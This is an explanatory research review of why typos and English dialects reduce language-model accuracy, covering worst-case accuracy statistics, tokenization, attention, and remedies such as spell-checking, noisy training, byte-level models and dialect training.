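A model can outrank another because the test happened to include questions that suited it. When both models answer the same questions, the uncertainty depends on how often only one of them succeeds. Let b be the number of questions that only the first model gets right in every version, and c the number that only the second does. With n questions, the standard error of the difference in worst-case accuracy is

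SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If the HellaSwag comparison used 1,000 questions, and one model was right and the other wrong on 200 of them, TNLG v2's 1.8-point lead over Cohere's model would have a standard error of 1.4 points and could easily be due to chance. The lead would have to be about 2.8 points, twice the standard error, to be reasonably convincing. Cohere's 1.2-point lead on the original questions would be similarly doubtful.

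Separate confidence intervals for each model are less useful for this purpose. Romanou and colleagues' intervals for the drops are wide and overlap, but they come from random selections of benchmarks, and a selection with several hard ones may raise every model's drop at once. Two models' intervals can therefore overlap even if one model nearly always loses less accuracy. An interval for the difference between the two models' drops would show more directly whether one loses less.

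Luck on the clean test can also make the top-scoring model look fragile. Suppose two models are equally good, but one gets a few close calls right by luck and scores 82% on the clean test, while the other scores 78%. If both then average 75% on the altered questions, the first model loses 7 points and the second only 3. Part of the first model's loss comes from its lucky clean score rather than from the alterations.

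Rankings on clean questions also depend on the prompt format. HELM tested OPT and Anthropic's model on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. When each model scored the answer options separately, OPT got 44.6% and Anthropic's model 44.4%. When the prompt listed all the options together, OPT fell to 30.9% and Anthropic's model rose to 69.6%, a lead of almost 39 points. An evaluator who wants to measure how typos affect a ranking therefore has to keep the rest of the prompt the same.

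### Which measure should guide the choice of a model?

Accuracy on questions written the way their users write is the most useful measure for most buyers. If 10% of users write in a dialect and the rest in Standard American English, the evaluator can weight the two scores at 10% and 90%. Worst-case accuracy is more useful when users will write the same question in many ways and every version needs a correct answer, as with a service that gives emergency advice to the public.

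The drop in accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a model. Someone who picked Model B over Model A because its accuracy drops less would get a model that answers fewer questions correctly in every version. The drop is more useful for judging how much a published score overstates the accuracy users will get. If a model scores 90% on a clean benchmark and usually loses 10 points on text like that of its users, a buyer should expect about 80%.

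Dialect makes the choice harder because the drop in accuracy also measures how unequally a model serves different groups. If one model scores 90% in Standard American English and 80% in African American English, and another scores 78% and 77%, the second treats the two groups more equally but serves both worse. When two models are equally accurate in African American English, the one with the smaller gap is less accurate in Standard American English, which doesn't benefit dialect speakers. The gap is still a good reason to demand improvements from a developer.

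A buyer can use leaderboard scores on clean text to rule out models that are far behind, since ordinary typos usually don't erase a lead of 15 or 20 points. When models score within a few points of each other, their order on clean text is weak evidence of which one best meets the buyer's needs. Testing them on real users' questions, with checked answers and the same prompt for every model, would show which one does.

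## Why do small changes of spelling or dialect mislead a model?

A typo breaks a familiar word into pieces that rarely appear together in the model's training data, and the model can't always identify the intended word. Typos do the most damage when they change something that can't be inferred from the rest of the text, such as a number. Dialect needs a different explanation, because most of its words have ordinary spellings. Single changes of grammar lower accuracy, but the reason is still uncertain.

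### How a typo changes the tokens

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes, finds the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text, joins that pair into a new token and repeats the process (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Broken Tokens?*). The tokenizer applies the same joins in the same order to new text, so common words usually end up as single tokens.

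In the tokenizers that Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) studied in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, "young" is a single token, but the typo "youneg" is split into "you" and "neg". The model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training that reflects how people use the token. The embedding of "young" reflects its links with age, while that of "you" reflects its use as a pronoun, and "neg" probably appears mostly in words like "negative". Neither piece has much to do with youth, so the model has to infer "young" from the combination and the context.

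Capitals and spaces change the tokens too. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) counts 22 distinct tokens among variants of one word that differ only in such details. A model has to learn that all of these stand for the same word. *TokSuite* (2025) found that tokenizers that keep whole words as tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typos, because one wrong character breaks up the word. Tokenizers that use smaller pieces split the correct and misspelled forms more similarly.

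### How a model puts a word back together

A model processes text in layers, and each layer updates the list of numbers for every token. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether the small model Llama2-7B reassembles broken words. They split words that are normally one token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". After each layer, they checked whether the numbers for the last piece were closer to the whole word's embedding than to any other token's.

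At the best layer, the model recovered more than 80% of correctly spelled words that had been deliberately split, but only about 40% of words that typos had broken up. Both groups reached the model in pieces, so splitting can't explain the whole difference. Missing, extra or swapped letters also make a word harder to identify. The test is strict, since a model may process a misspelled word well enough to answer a question without matching it exactly.

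Larger models handle typos better. Tsuji and colleagues gave models dictionary definitions and asked for the word. They kept only the definitions that each model answered correctly, then added one random letter or digit to the most important token in each. The 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 still gave the right word for 86% of the definitions, and the 27-billion-parameter version did so for 95%.

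Some neurons, the model's basic computing units, respond especially to typos. Turning off the 0.5% that responded most lowered the smallest Gemma's accuracy from 86% to 73% with typos, but also from 100% to 84% without them. These neurons evidently help with language in general, so the model doesn't seem to have a separate spellchecker.

### Does splitting words cause the errors?

Splitting words into unusual tokens doesn't seem to be the main problem on its own. Zheng and colleagues tested splitting without misspelling by giving models correctly spelled text in randomly chosen tokens instead of the usual ones. On GSM8K's maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B lost 6.1 points and Llama 3.1 8B lost 11.7. The random splitting affected the entire prompt, yet the same Llama model lost more, 18 points, in Zhu and colleagues' main test, where keyboard noise altered only one word in ten. The comparison is rough,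 because the prompts differed and Llama's losses vary a lot between Zhu and colleagues' own experiments.

English may also be an unusually easy case. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) ran similar tests in 27 languages. Random splitting lowered the average scores of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B by 24%, 11% and 10% of their original values. Scores in English were comparatively stable, while scores fell more in languages whose words normally take more tokens. This may help to explain why typos reduce accuracy more in some languages than in others.

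*Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that models generally do better on inputs where the tokenizer splits no word into several tokens. This is weaker evidence, because the words that tokenizers split are mostly rare, such as "ostriches", and questions with rare words may be harder anyway.

#### Filler, padding and typos

Typos make a prompt stranger, and they also make it longer because misspelled words need more tokens. To separate the two effects, Zhu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the same 500 GSM8K problems in five versions. They measured fragmentation as the number of new tokens the change introduced, divided by the number of tokens in the clean prompt.

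| Version | Average tokens | Fragmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59 | 0% | 69.4% |
| Filler such as "um" | 63 | 1.0% | 68.6% |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 1.0% | 66.2% |
| Keyboard noise | 62 | 8.0% | 64.2% |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 7.9% | 68.2% |

Filler words made the prompt longest and did almost no harm, so length isn't the problem. Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm to fragmentation, because accuracy was lower with keyboard noise than with padding of the same length. But that gap is only 2 points, or ten questions. If the two versions gave different results on a fifth of the questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of this size. Swapped letters caused as much fragmentation as keyboard noise, yet accuracy with them was 2 points higher than with padding. Average accuracy across the two typo versions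 was 66.2%, the same as with padding.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the swapped letters don't fit, and rely instead on a larger analysis of 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the clean question correctly. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an answer turning wrong depend on fragmentation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × fragmentation

Here p is the probability that the answer turns wrong. An increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation multiplied the odds of a wrong turn by 1.93, which would raise a 20% chance to about 33%. When the formula also included the number of added tokens, the odds ratio for fragmentation rose to 2.84.

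This is good evidence that answers fail more often when the text is more fragmented, but weaker evidence that fragmentation is the reason. The cases range from typos in 5% of the words to 30%, and texts with more typos have both more fragments and more lost letters, so fragmentation may only be a measure of how badly the typos damaged the text.

A test with Llama 3.3 70B gave a similar result. Confusing similar-looking characters in 20% of the words, as scanning software might, caused 15.4% fragmentation on GSM8K and lowered accuracy from 95% to 93%. Swapping letters caused only 4.8% fragmentation but lowered accuracy to 79%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning errors produce familiar pieces, while swaps produce strange ones. But on BoolQ, swaps caused slightly more fragmentation than on GSM8K and didn't lower accuracy, so strange pieces evidently weren't enough to mislead this model.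 Changed numbers are a simpler explanation for its loss on GSM8K.

### Do fragments draw attention away from the evidence?

Zhu and colleagues propose that typos also distract the model, an effect they call "attention diversion". Attention is the process by which a model uses information from other tokens to update each token. It gives every earlier token a share:

share of token i's attention that goes to token j = e^(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ e^(sᵢₖ)

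The score sᵢⱼ measures how relevant token j is to token i. The attention shares add up to 1, so any attention to a fragment leaves less for the rest of the text.

In one GSM8K problem, keyboard noise split words into fragments, raising the number of tokens from 48 to 63. The fragments received 67% of the attention across four of Llama 3.1 8B's middle layers, and the model answered 4 instead of 14. That share is not typical. With keyboard noise in 10% of the words, altered tokens received on average 8% of the attention in Llama, 10% in Mistral, 15% in Gemma and 24% in Qwen. Llama's 8% is no more than one might expect if attention were spread evenly over the words. Yet Llama lost slightly more accuracy than Qwen, which gave altered tokens three times as much attention.

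Where typos occur matters more than how much attention the model gives them. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, swaps in an irrelevant sentence did little harm, even though the model still attended to the swapped fragments.

They also reduced Llama's attention to tokens with unusual internal values. Accuracy fell, by as much as 31 points on GSM8K. They conclude that the model needs the fragments to work out the intended words. That is plausible, but interfering with attention can damage a model for other reasons. When Tsuji and colleagues turned off a random 1.5% of the attention heads (units that each calculate their own attention shares) in the largest Gemma 2 model, its accuracy on correctly spelled definitions fell from 100% to 35%.

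Tsuji and colleagues also found that the heads that responded most to typos spread their attention widely instead of focusing on particular tokens. This fits poorly with the idea that fragments capture attention, but both findings could be true. The first concerns a few heads processing a short definition with a single typo, while the second is an average over all heads in longer texts.

#### The restoration test

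Zhu and colleagues' most ambitious experiment tried to repair the attention and the words separately. They gave four models 100 GSM8K problems with swapped letters in 10% of the words. Inside each model, they restored the attention scores from the clean prompt, or the embeddings of the clean words, or both. They report the result as a share of the loss:

recovery = (accuracy after repair − accuracy with typos) / (clean accuracy − accuracy with typos)

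The table converts the changes back into percentage points.

| Model | Loss from typos | Clean attention only | Clean words only | Both | Recovery with both (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | −14 | +19 | +24 | 71% (41 to 103) |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | −6 | +6 | +13 | 54% (17 to 94) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | −13 | −6 | +10 | 45% (9 to 79) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | −23 | +3 | −7 | −50% (−300 to 18) |

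Using only the attention pattern from the clean text lowered accuracy in every model, and in three of them the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues explain that attending to the right place doesn't help if the model finds the wrong word there. The clean pattern may also disrupt how the model reassembles split words. Kaplan and colleagues found that, in the first two layers, the last piece of a split word draws heavily on the earlier pieces. An attention pattern from unbroken words may not support this.

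Restoring the clean words alone clearly helped only Llama. Restoring both the words and the attention recovered between 45% and 71% of the loss in three models, but Qwen ended up with seven fewer correct answers than before the repair. Zhu and colleagues conclude that typos damage the words and the attention together, and that repairing only one doesn't work.

The evidence that diverted attention does harm of its own is weaker than this suggests. Compared with restoring only the words, restoring both the words and the attention gained 5 points in Llama, 7 in Mistral and 16 in Gemma, but lost 10 in Qwen. Each result is based on 100 questions, so several of these differences could be due to chance. The words were also restored imperfectly, because the prompt kept its extra tokens. If "young" had been split into two tokens, both received the embedding of "young".

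The swaps could also change numbers. Restoring the words therefore restored the correct quantities too, which would raise the model's score even if fragments had no effect on attention. Repeating the test without changing any numbers would remove this problem.

### Why arithmetic suffers from changed numbers

Suppose a problem begins "Mia buys 15 appels and eats 4." The rest of the sentence makes it obvious that "appels" means apples. But if a typo turns "15" into "51", nothing in the problem reveals the mistake, because the quantity appears only once and 51 is as plausible as 15.

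A changed number doesn't have to cause fragmentation, because "51" is as ordinary a token as "15". Zhu and colleagues make this point, though it conflicts with their statement that fragmentation is necessary for harm. In their analysis of GSM8K errors, a swap in a number was the only reliable predictor of an error. The share of altered tokens and the amount of diverted attention did not clearly improve the prediction.

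Tokenization can cause errors with numbers even when every digit is correct. Llama 3.1 splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. An extra or missing digit near the start of a long number would shift all the groups after it. School maths problems rarely contain such long numbers, so digit grouping probably explains little of the loss on GSM8K.

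A typo can mislead a model when the rest of the text doesn't show which word was meant. On a keyboard, "r" is next to "t", so a slip can turn "cat" into "car". If the sentence makes sense with either word, the model has no way to tell that anything is wrong. The same happens when a typo changes the one word that distinguishes two answer options.

### Why can models read badly scrambled text?

These losses seem to conflict with evidence that models can read text most people would find illegible. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled all the letters in every word of news sentences, so that "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters" became "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". When asked to restore the originals, GPT-4 removed about 95% of the errors, measured by the number of single-letter edits needed to reach the correct text. When it answered questions about scrambled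 passages, it kept 87.8% of the accuracy it had gained from the unscrambled ones.

Scrambling is easier to undo than it looks because it keeps all the original letters, whereas a keyboard slip replaces one. Only a few words share the same letters, such as "form" and "from", which *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) calls "collapsing words". The researchers also left digits alone, and in the news test they scrambled only the passage, not the question or answer options, so the model could match "oJn amRh" to "Jon Rahm" among the options.

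Results on maths problems fit the explanation that lost information reduces accuracy more than strange tokens do, at least for strong models. When every word was scrambled but the digits were left intact, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 66.9% to 64.2%, while the weaker GPT-3.5's fell from 52.8% to 29.9%. Smaller models probably fail for both reasons, because they misread more words and also can't recover changed numbers.

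The effect also depends on how badly the words are damaged. *Word Form Matters* (2025) found that models rebuild the meaning of scrambled words gradually from layer to layer, and almost completely when the scrambling is light. But even rare misreadings can noticeably lower accuracy. If a model reads each misspelled word correctly 98% of the time, it has about a 90% chance of reading every word correctly in a question with five misspellings. A misread word doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, but a long problem gives the model many chances to make a mistake.

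Yu and colleagues' French tests suggest that many errors occur when the model only slightly favours one answer over another, so a small change in the numbers inside it can switch its answer even if it has recognised every word.

None of this fully explains why GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 points when keyboard noise altered a tenth of the words. Such a recent model can presumably read the altered words at least as well as GPT-4 could in 2023. Irreplaceable words, close calls and the small sample could account for some of the loss, but nobody outside OpenAI can examine the model's internal processing to find out.

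### Why does dialect mislead models?

Fragmentation can't be the main reason for errors on dialect. "How many hearts do an octopus have?" contains only common words in their usual spellings. A few dialect spellings, such as "Imma", may split into pieces, but most of the grammatical changes in the accuracy tests only add, remove or rearrange ordinary words.

#### Unfamiliar text

A natural explanation is that models have seen too little dialect in training. If so, dialect questions should be harder for a model to predict. Researchers often measure this with perplexity, which uses the same token probabilities as bits per byte:

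perplexity = e^(−(1/N) × Σᵢ ln p(tᵢ))

N is the number of tokens, and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token i. A perplexity of 50 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens.

Pan and colleagues measured the perplexity of their converted questions with a separate model, whose public training data didn't appear to contain text altered in this way. The table lists these figures beside GPT-4o-mini's losses over all questions. The original questions had an average perplexity of about 47 for SciQ and between 31 and 79 for MMLU, depending on which questions the rules could convert.

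| Dialect | MMLU perplexity | MMLU drop | SciQ perplexity | SciQ drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano | 77 | 0.7 | 94 | 0.1 |
| Appalachian | 128 | 1.0 | 153 | 0.5 |
| Southern | 196 | 1.3 | 224 | 0.5 |
| African American | 260 | 1.8 | 241 | 0.7 |
| Indian | 439 | 2.6 | 493 | 1.2 |
| Singaporean | 959 | 2.8 | 1,196 | 1.6 |

On both SciQ and BoolQ, the dialects with higher perplexity also have larger drops in accuracy, apart from one tie. But perplexity poorly predicts the size of the drop. Singaporean English raised perplexity about 25-fold on SciQ and lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by only 1.6 points, while African American English roughly doubled perplexity on BoolQ and lowered the model's accuracy by 1.8 points.

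The matching order could also arise simply because the rules change more of a question in Singaporean English than in Chicano English. More changes would raise perplexity and lower accuracy even if neither caused the other. Lin and colleagues' comparison of dialect with typos is also evidence against perplexity as a full explanation.

Pan and colleagues offer the shortage of dialect in training data only as a possible cause. A proper test would train otherwise identical models on different amounts of dialect, which none of these studies did.

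#### Unfamiliar grammar

The evidence for grammar is stronger, because Pan and colleagues tested one rule at a time and kept the rest of the question the same. Besides the change from "there" to "it", two rules stood out. Using "y'all" for "you" lowered accuracy by 1.3 points where the rule applied, and dropping "is" or "are" before a noun phrase lowered it by 1.0. These edits caused errors, while others, such as leaving out "the", rarely did.

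Pan and colleagues also report that each of these three features accounts for at least 45% of the loss from a full dialect conversion on the questions where it applies. That figure is less convincing because it covers only questions the model had first answered correctly, so accuracy could only fall. A feature can therefore appear to explain much of the loss even if its grammar isn't especially confusing.

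#### Words with different meanings

A model may also read a dialect word in its standard sense. In a dialect question that begins "is it a difference between", "it" means "there", but a reader who doesn't know the dialect might think it refers to something mentioned earlier. Double negatives are riskier because reading one literally reverses the meaning.

Such misreadings don't seem to cause most of the errors. If they did, changes to negation should do unusual harm. But when Pan and colleagues analysed more than 535,000 answers, they found that changes to negation lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 9%, which is typical of the 13 kinds of grammatical change they compared.

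Some of the errors are also hard to explain as misreadings, because no sensible reading of the changed wording would change the answer. When a question asked how many kilocalories "are there" in a gram of ethanol, GPT-4o-mini correctly chose 7.1, but when the question asked how many "is it", the model chose 8.1.

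## What reduces the loss?

No remedy reliably removes the loss from typos or dialect. Spell-checking has little effect, and having a model rewrite the question can lower accuracy more than the typos did. Step-by-step reasoning often raises accuracy on misspelled questions, but it tends to raise accuracy on clean ones too, so most of the gap remains. Changes to training and design look more promising, though researchers have tested many of them only on small models or with unrealistic typos.

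Worst-case accuracy is a harder test of a remedy than average accuracy. If a model fails on five misspelled versions of a question and a spell-checker lets it answer four of them correctly, average accuracy rises, but the question still counts as a failure for worst-case accuracy. Nearly all published tests report averages, so readers have to infer the effect on the worst case from how each remedy works.

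### Spell-checking and rewriting

A spell-checker replaces each word that isn't in its dictionary with a similar word that is. Zhu and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, with 100 questions from each of two benchmarks and typos in 10% of the words. They also tried a prompt designed for noisy text, and having the model repair the text before answering. They report each result as a share of the lost accuracy, which the table converts into percentages of correct answers.

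| Method | BoolQ, keyboard noise | BoolQ, swapped letters | GSM8K, keyboard noise | GSM8K, swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 83 | 83 | 81 | 81 |
| Typos, no remedy | 73 | 73 | 65 | 67 |
| Spell-checker | 76 | 72 | 67 | 63 |
| Noise-aware prompt | 58 | 65 | 61 | 60 |
| Repair by the same model | 13 | 11 | 73 | 67 |

The spell-checker changed the score by at most four questions in 100, which could easily be due to chance. Having the model repair the text itself recovered half of the loss on maths problems with keyboard noise, but lowered its BoolQ score to 13%. Zhu and colleagues found that the model had rewritten parts of the passage that the question depended on. The 13% score is also far below the 50% expected from guessing yes or no, so many replies probably contained no answer that the grader could read.

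A larger rewriter, Llama 3.3 70B, recovered all of the loss on BoolQ with keyboard noise and none of it in the other three conditions. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the rewriter's ability isn't the problem. The failures are puzzling because the same model lost only about a point when it directly answered maths problems with keyboard noise, so it could evidently handle the noise. Perhaps it often returned the text unchanged. Anyone with access to the larger model would do better to have it answer the questions directly.

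#### Why a corrector picks the wrong word

A spelling corrector can choose the wrong word because several real words can be equally close to a typo. If a swap turns "horse" into "hrose", a corrector that chooses the most common word within two edits might replace it with "those" or "house". A corrector may also change rare names that its dictionary doesn't contain. When Zhu and colleagues replaced suspicious words with the nearest word in the vocabulary, accuracy on BoolQ with swapped letters fell from 83% to 65%.

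A more careful corrector looked for words that were rare, surprising in context or split into unusually many tokens, and it found most of the typos. But it restored the original word only 67% to 70% of the time, and nearly a quarter of its repairs were false. Accuracy didn't clearly improve for any of the four models on either benchmark. A wrong word that reads naturally can do more harm than a misspelled one, because nothing in the text suggests a mistake.

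A 70% success rate at repairing misspelled words is especially poor for the worst case. If a question has five misspelled words and each repair succeeds independently, the corrector restores all five only 17% of the time. It also can't repair a changed number. Accuracy returned to its original level when Zhu and colleagues put back the exact tokens of the clean text, but that recreated the original input, and a real corrector doesn't have the clean text to copy from.

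### Why "correcting" a dialect is different

The same tools could translate a question from African American English into Standard American English before the model reads it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* argues that this erases the dialect instead of reducing the bias against it. It cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful and wanted to choose when a model uses their dialect.

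The objection is weaker when the translation is hidden and used only to answer a factual question, because it doesn't replace anyone's words. This might help, but it can lose distinctions such as the "be" that marks a habit. The translator also has to understand the dialect, and a model that can translate it reliably could presumably answer the original question.

### Reasoning and in-context examples

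Reasoning step by step can help a model work out what a garbled word was meant to be. Romanou and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 with typos, deleted function words and inserted spaces. Reasoning reduced the average drop in accuracy only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. It raised overall accuracy by 2.3 points, more than five times that reduction, since 4% of answers were right only with reasoning and 1.7% only without it. The alterations also lowered GPT-5's ratings of the quality of the reasoning.

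GPT-4o shows even more clearly why the drop is a poor way to judge this remedy. Zhu and colleagues tested it with and without step-by-step reasoning on 100 questions per benchmark:

| Test | Text | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Clean | 42% | 90% |
| GSM8K | Keyboard noise | 50% | 86% |
| GSM8K | Swapped letters | 40% | 70% |
| Average of the other three | Clean | 89.0% | 86.7% |
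| Average of the other three | Keyboard noise | 79.3% | 81.0% |
| Average of the other three | Swapped letters | 86.0% | 86.3% |

Reasoning raised accuracy on maths problems with swapped letters by 30 points, even though the accuracy lost to the swaps grew from 2 points to 20. It is therefore the better choice for misspelled maths problems. Reasoning made little difference on the other benchmarks, and GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to typos with its thinking mode on than off.

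Reasoning may help the worst case less than the average, because longer replies tend to vary more between runs, as Atil and colleagues found.

Adding more in-context examples doesn't eliminate the loss from misspellings. Zhao and colleagues gave instruction-tuned models zero, one, three or five solved examples. The Gemma and Qwen models scored higher with up to three examples, but the difference between their clean and misspelled scores hardly changed. For OLMo, which was trained mostly on English, more examples didn't help and sometimes lowered the score. Examples show a model what kind of answer to give, but they don't teach it to read misspelled words.

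### Training on noisy text

Developers can add typos to the training text so that a model learns to treat "heartts" like "hearts". *Typoglycemia under the Hood* cites a 2018 study in which this method reduced the damage from noise. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024) warns that the method can also lower performance on clean text, so developers have to choose the amount of noise carefully.

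Training on one kind of error may not protect a model against others. In Belinkov and Bisk's early translation tests, systems trained on one kind of typo handled that kind well but often did poorly on others. Training on a mixture gave broader protection.

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It measured how far noise in the text moved a model's output probabilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities don't change. Extra training on either altered characters or altered words reduced the divergence from 0.30 to 0.17 for character noise, and from 0.17 to 0.15 for word noise. A lower divergence means that the probabilities are more stable, but not necessarily that more answers are correct.

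Large models have seen many real typos because their training data comes largely from the web. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is why models handle realistic typos better than random ones. They also suspect that instruction tuning relies too heavily on clean prompts. An obvious experiment would be to add misspelled requests to instruction tuning and report scores on both clean and misspelled prompts.

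### Varying the tokens

A tokenizer normally splits a word the same way every time. Subword regularization varies the split during training, so that "young" might appear whole in one sentence and as "yo" and "ung" in another. A common version, BPE-dropout, randomly skips some of the joins that byte-pair encoding would make. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) explains that varying the splits should make a model less dependent on any one of them. The method need not reduce accuracy on clean text, since an earlier study that the paper describes found gains of up to 2.5 points on a multilingual benchmark.

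*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on text split into tokens at random. The model then performed better when text was split in unusual ways, including ways chosen to make it fail. BPE-dropout produces some splits much more often than others, and methods that sampled splits more evenly performed as well as BPE-dropout or better.

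These tests split unchanged text into tokens in unusual ways, so they don't show how much the method helps with typos. The method can only address the harm from unfamiliar tokens. Missing and changed letters would remain a problem even for a model that handled every split perfectly.

### Reading bytes instead of tokens

A byte-level model reads text one byte at a time instead of in word pieces, so "heartts" differs from "hearts" by only one extra unit. *ByT5* (2021) introduced a model of this kind and compared it with mT5, a similar model that reads word pieces. ByT5's performance dropped less than mT5's under every kind of noise tested, including noise that neither model had seen in training.

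*Word-Level Representation From Bytes For Language Modeling* (2022) points out that ByT5 was trained on web text that already contained noise. This could explain part of its advantage over models trained on cleaner text, but not its advantage over mT5, which was trained on the same data.

#### Which changes do bytes help with?

*Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) tested its byte-level model with five kinds of character noise, which later studies reused. One of these, *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), trained several models on the same clean text and tested them on HellaSwag, where guessing scores 25%. The token model scored 54.5% on the original questions. The table compares it with SpaceByte++, one of the byte-level models, on altered ones:

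| Change | Token model | SpaceByte++ |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals with a space between all letters | 31.1% | 31.0% |
| Dropped letters | 29.9% | 30.9% |
| Random capitals | 27.1% | 35.8% |
| Repeated letters | 27.8% | 29.3% |
| All capitals | 38.9% | 54.0% |
| Average | 30.9% | 36.2% |

About 90% of SpaceByte++'s advantage comes from the two tests that only change capitals. With dropped or repeated letters, which are more like typos, it gained at most 1.5 points. The study's own model, H-Net, had the highest average. Both models in the table scored so close to guessing on dropped letters that the test may have been too severe to separate them. Lighter, more realistic typos would be more informative.

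*TokSuite* compares 14 models of about a billion parameters that differ only in their tokenizers. On English noise such as typos and spacing errors, the byte-level model lost 14% of its clean score, hardly better than the average of 15%. It did much better on spelling and grammar mistakes in English, where it lost 4% against an average of 11%. On noise in the other four languages, it lost 18% against an average of 21%.

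The most robust model used TokenMonster, a tokenizer with a small English vocabulary. The tokenizer limits the number of ways the same word can appear, so capitals or a preceding space make less difference to the model. The model's average loss across all the tests was 17%, compared with 24% for the whole group, but it was less accurate on the clean questions. Increasing a model's size from 300 million to 1 billion parameters left the loss at 26%, and a version with 7 billion parameters still lost 22%.

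Korean results favour small tokens more clearly. *KOMBO* (2026) raised the share of typos from 0% to 40% in a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Models whose tokens were single characters, or the letters within them, lost accuracy gradually, while models with larger tokens were highly vulnerable to the typos.

#### The cost of bytes

Byte-level models are slower because they split the same text into more tokens. In *TokSuite*, every model trained on 100 billion tokens, which was about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level model and 471 gigabytes for the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer.

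*Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) converts an existing token model into a byte-level model, which takes less compute than training a new one. The models it compares scored between 69.7% and 73.8% on clean HellaSwag questions and averaged between 48.9% and 58.2% across the five kinds of noise. A second stage of training made the converted models less robust, especially when spaces separated all the letters.

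*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) keeps the ordinary tokenizer but builds each token's embedding from its bytes, so that tokens with similar spellings start with similar embeddings. With these embeddings, a single typo changed a small model's most likely next word less often. The test used only 110 pairs of prompts and measured stability rather than accuracy. The method also couldn't supply facts the model hadn't learned.

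Some of the evidence that new model designs reduce the loss is weak. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 29.00% over clean and altered HellaSwag questions, compared with 27.73% for a standard design. Both scores are too close to the 25% expected from guessing to show much about how either model handles typos.

### Merging spellings and proving robustness

Another approach is to give the model the same input for every version of a question. For example, XGLM's tokenizer converts decorative Unicode letters to plain ones. In *TokSuite*, decorative letters lowered scores by 53% on average, but by only 11% for the model with this tokenizer. However, the conversion also prevents the model from writing decorative letters.

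*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to typos. The method groups words with their possible misspellings and gives the model only each group's label. If every permitted typo in a sentence leads to the same labels, the model's answer can't change, so those typos can't lower its accuracy on that sentence. If the typos lead to a few different sets of labels, a tester can find the worst case by checking every set.

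On six language-understanding tasks, a system that combined this method with the 2018 model BERT averaged 71.3% accuracy against every typo in a defined family. An earlier system that corrected typos averaged 35.3% against a simple search for harmful ones. The gain in worst-case accuracy doesn't depend on which typos the testers tried. But the method merges words, which discards information and lowers accuracy on text without typos.

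Other certified methods keep the words separate. Some calculate the range of values that each number inside a model could take under any permitted edit, and certify an answer if it would still score highest throughout those ranges. In large models the ranges usually become too wide to prove anything. Others run the model on many random variations of the text and take a majority vote, which supports a statistical guarantee but multiplies the computation needed for each answer. All these guarantees cover only the edits that their definitions permit.

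### Training on dialect

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) lists three that help models handle text in a dialect: TADA, HyperLoRA and LoRDD. None of them addresses whether a model can write the dialect.

Painter and colleagues instead retrained whole models on about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, covering 18 varieties of English, and then applied ordinary instruction tuning. They tested the models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks in standard English, and on *VALUE*'s versions of such tasks in African American English.

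| Model | GLUE before | GLUE after | VALUE before | VALUE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 | 64.0 | 56.1 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 43.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 43.7 |

The gap between standard English and African American English narrowed for all three models, but only Qwen became much better at the dialect. Gemma got worse at both, and its gap narrowed because its standard score fell by 12 points and its dialect score by 9. Qwen's gain is promising because the training didn't target African American English. However, all three models lost accuracy in standard English, which limits how far worst-case accuracy over both versions can rise.

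#### Understanding a dialect and writing it

These models still mostly wrote neutral standard English. To change that, Painter and colleagues trained other versions on replies that Multi-VALUE's rules had converted into Australian, Indian or Northern British English. Two people familiar with each variety compared replies from the resulting Llama model with those from the ordinary one. Excluding ties, they judged the new model's replies more dialectal in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English.

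Learning to write a dialect didn't improve understanding as much as the broader training did. The versions of Qwen trained on converted replies scored between 52.9 and 58.3 on VALUE, compared with 65.6 after the broader training. The two kinds of training also used different data, so their different aims may not explain the whole gap.

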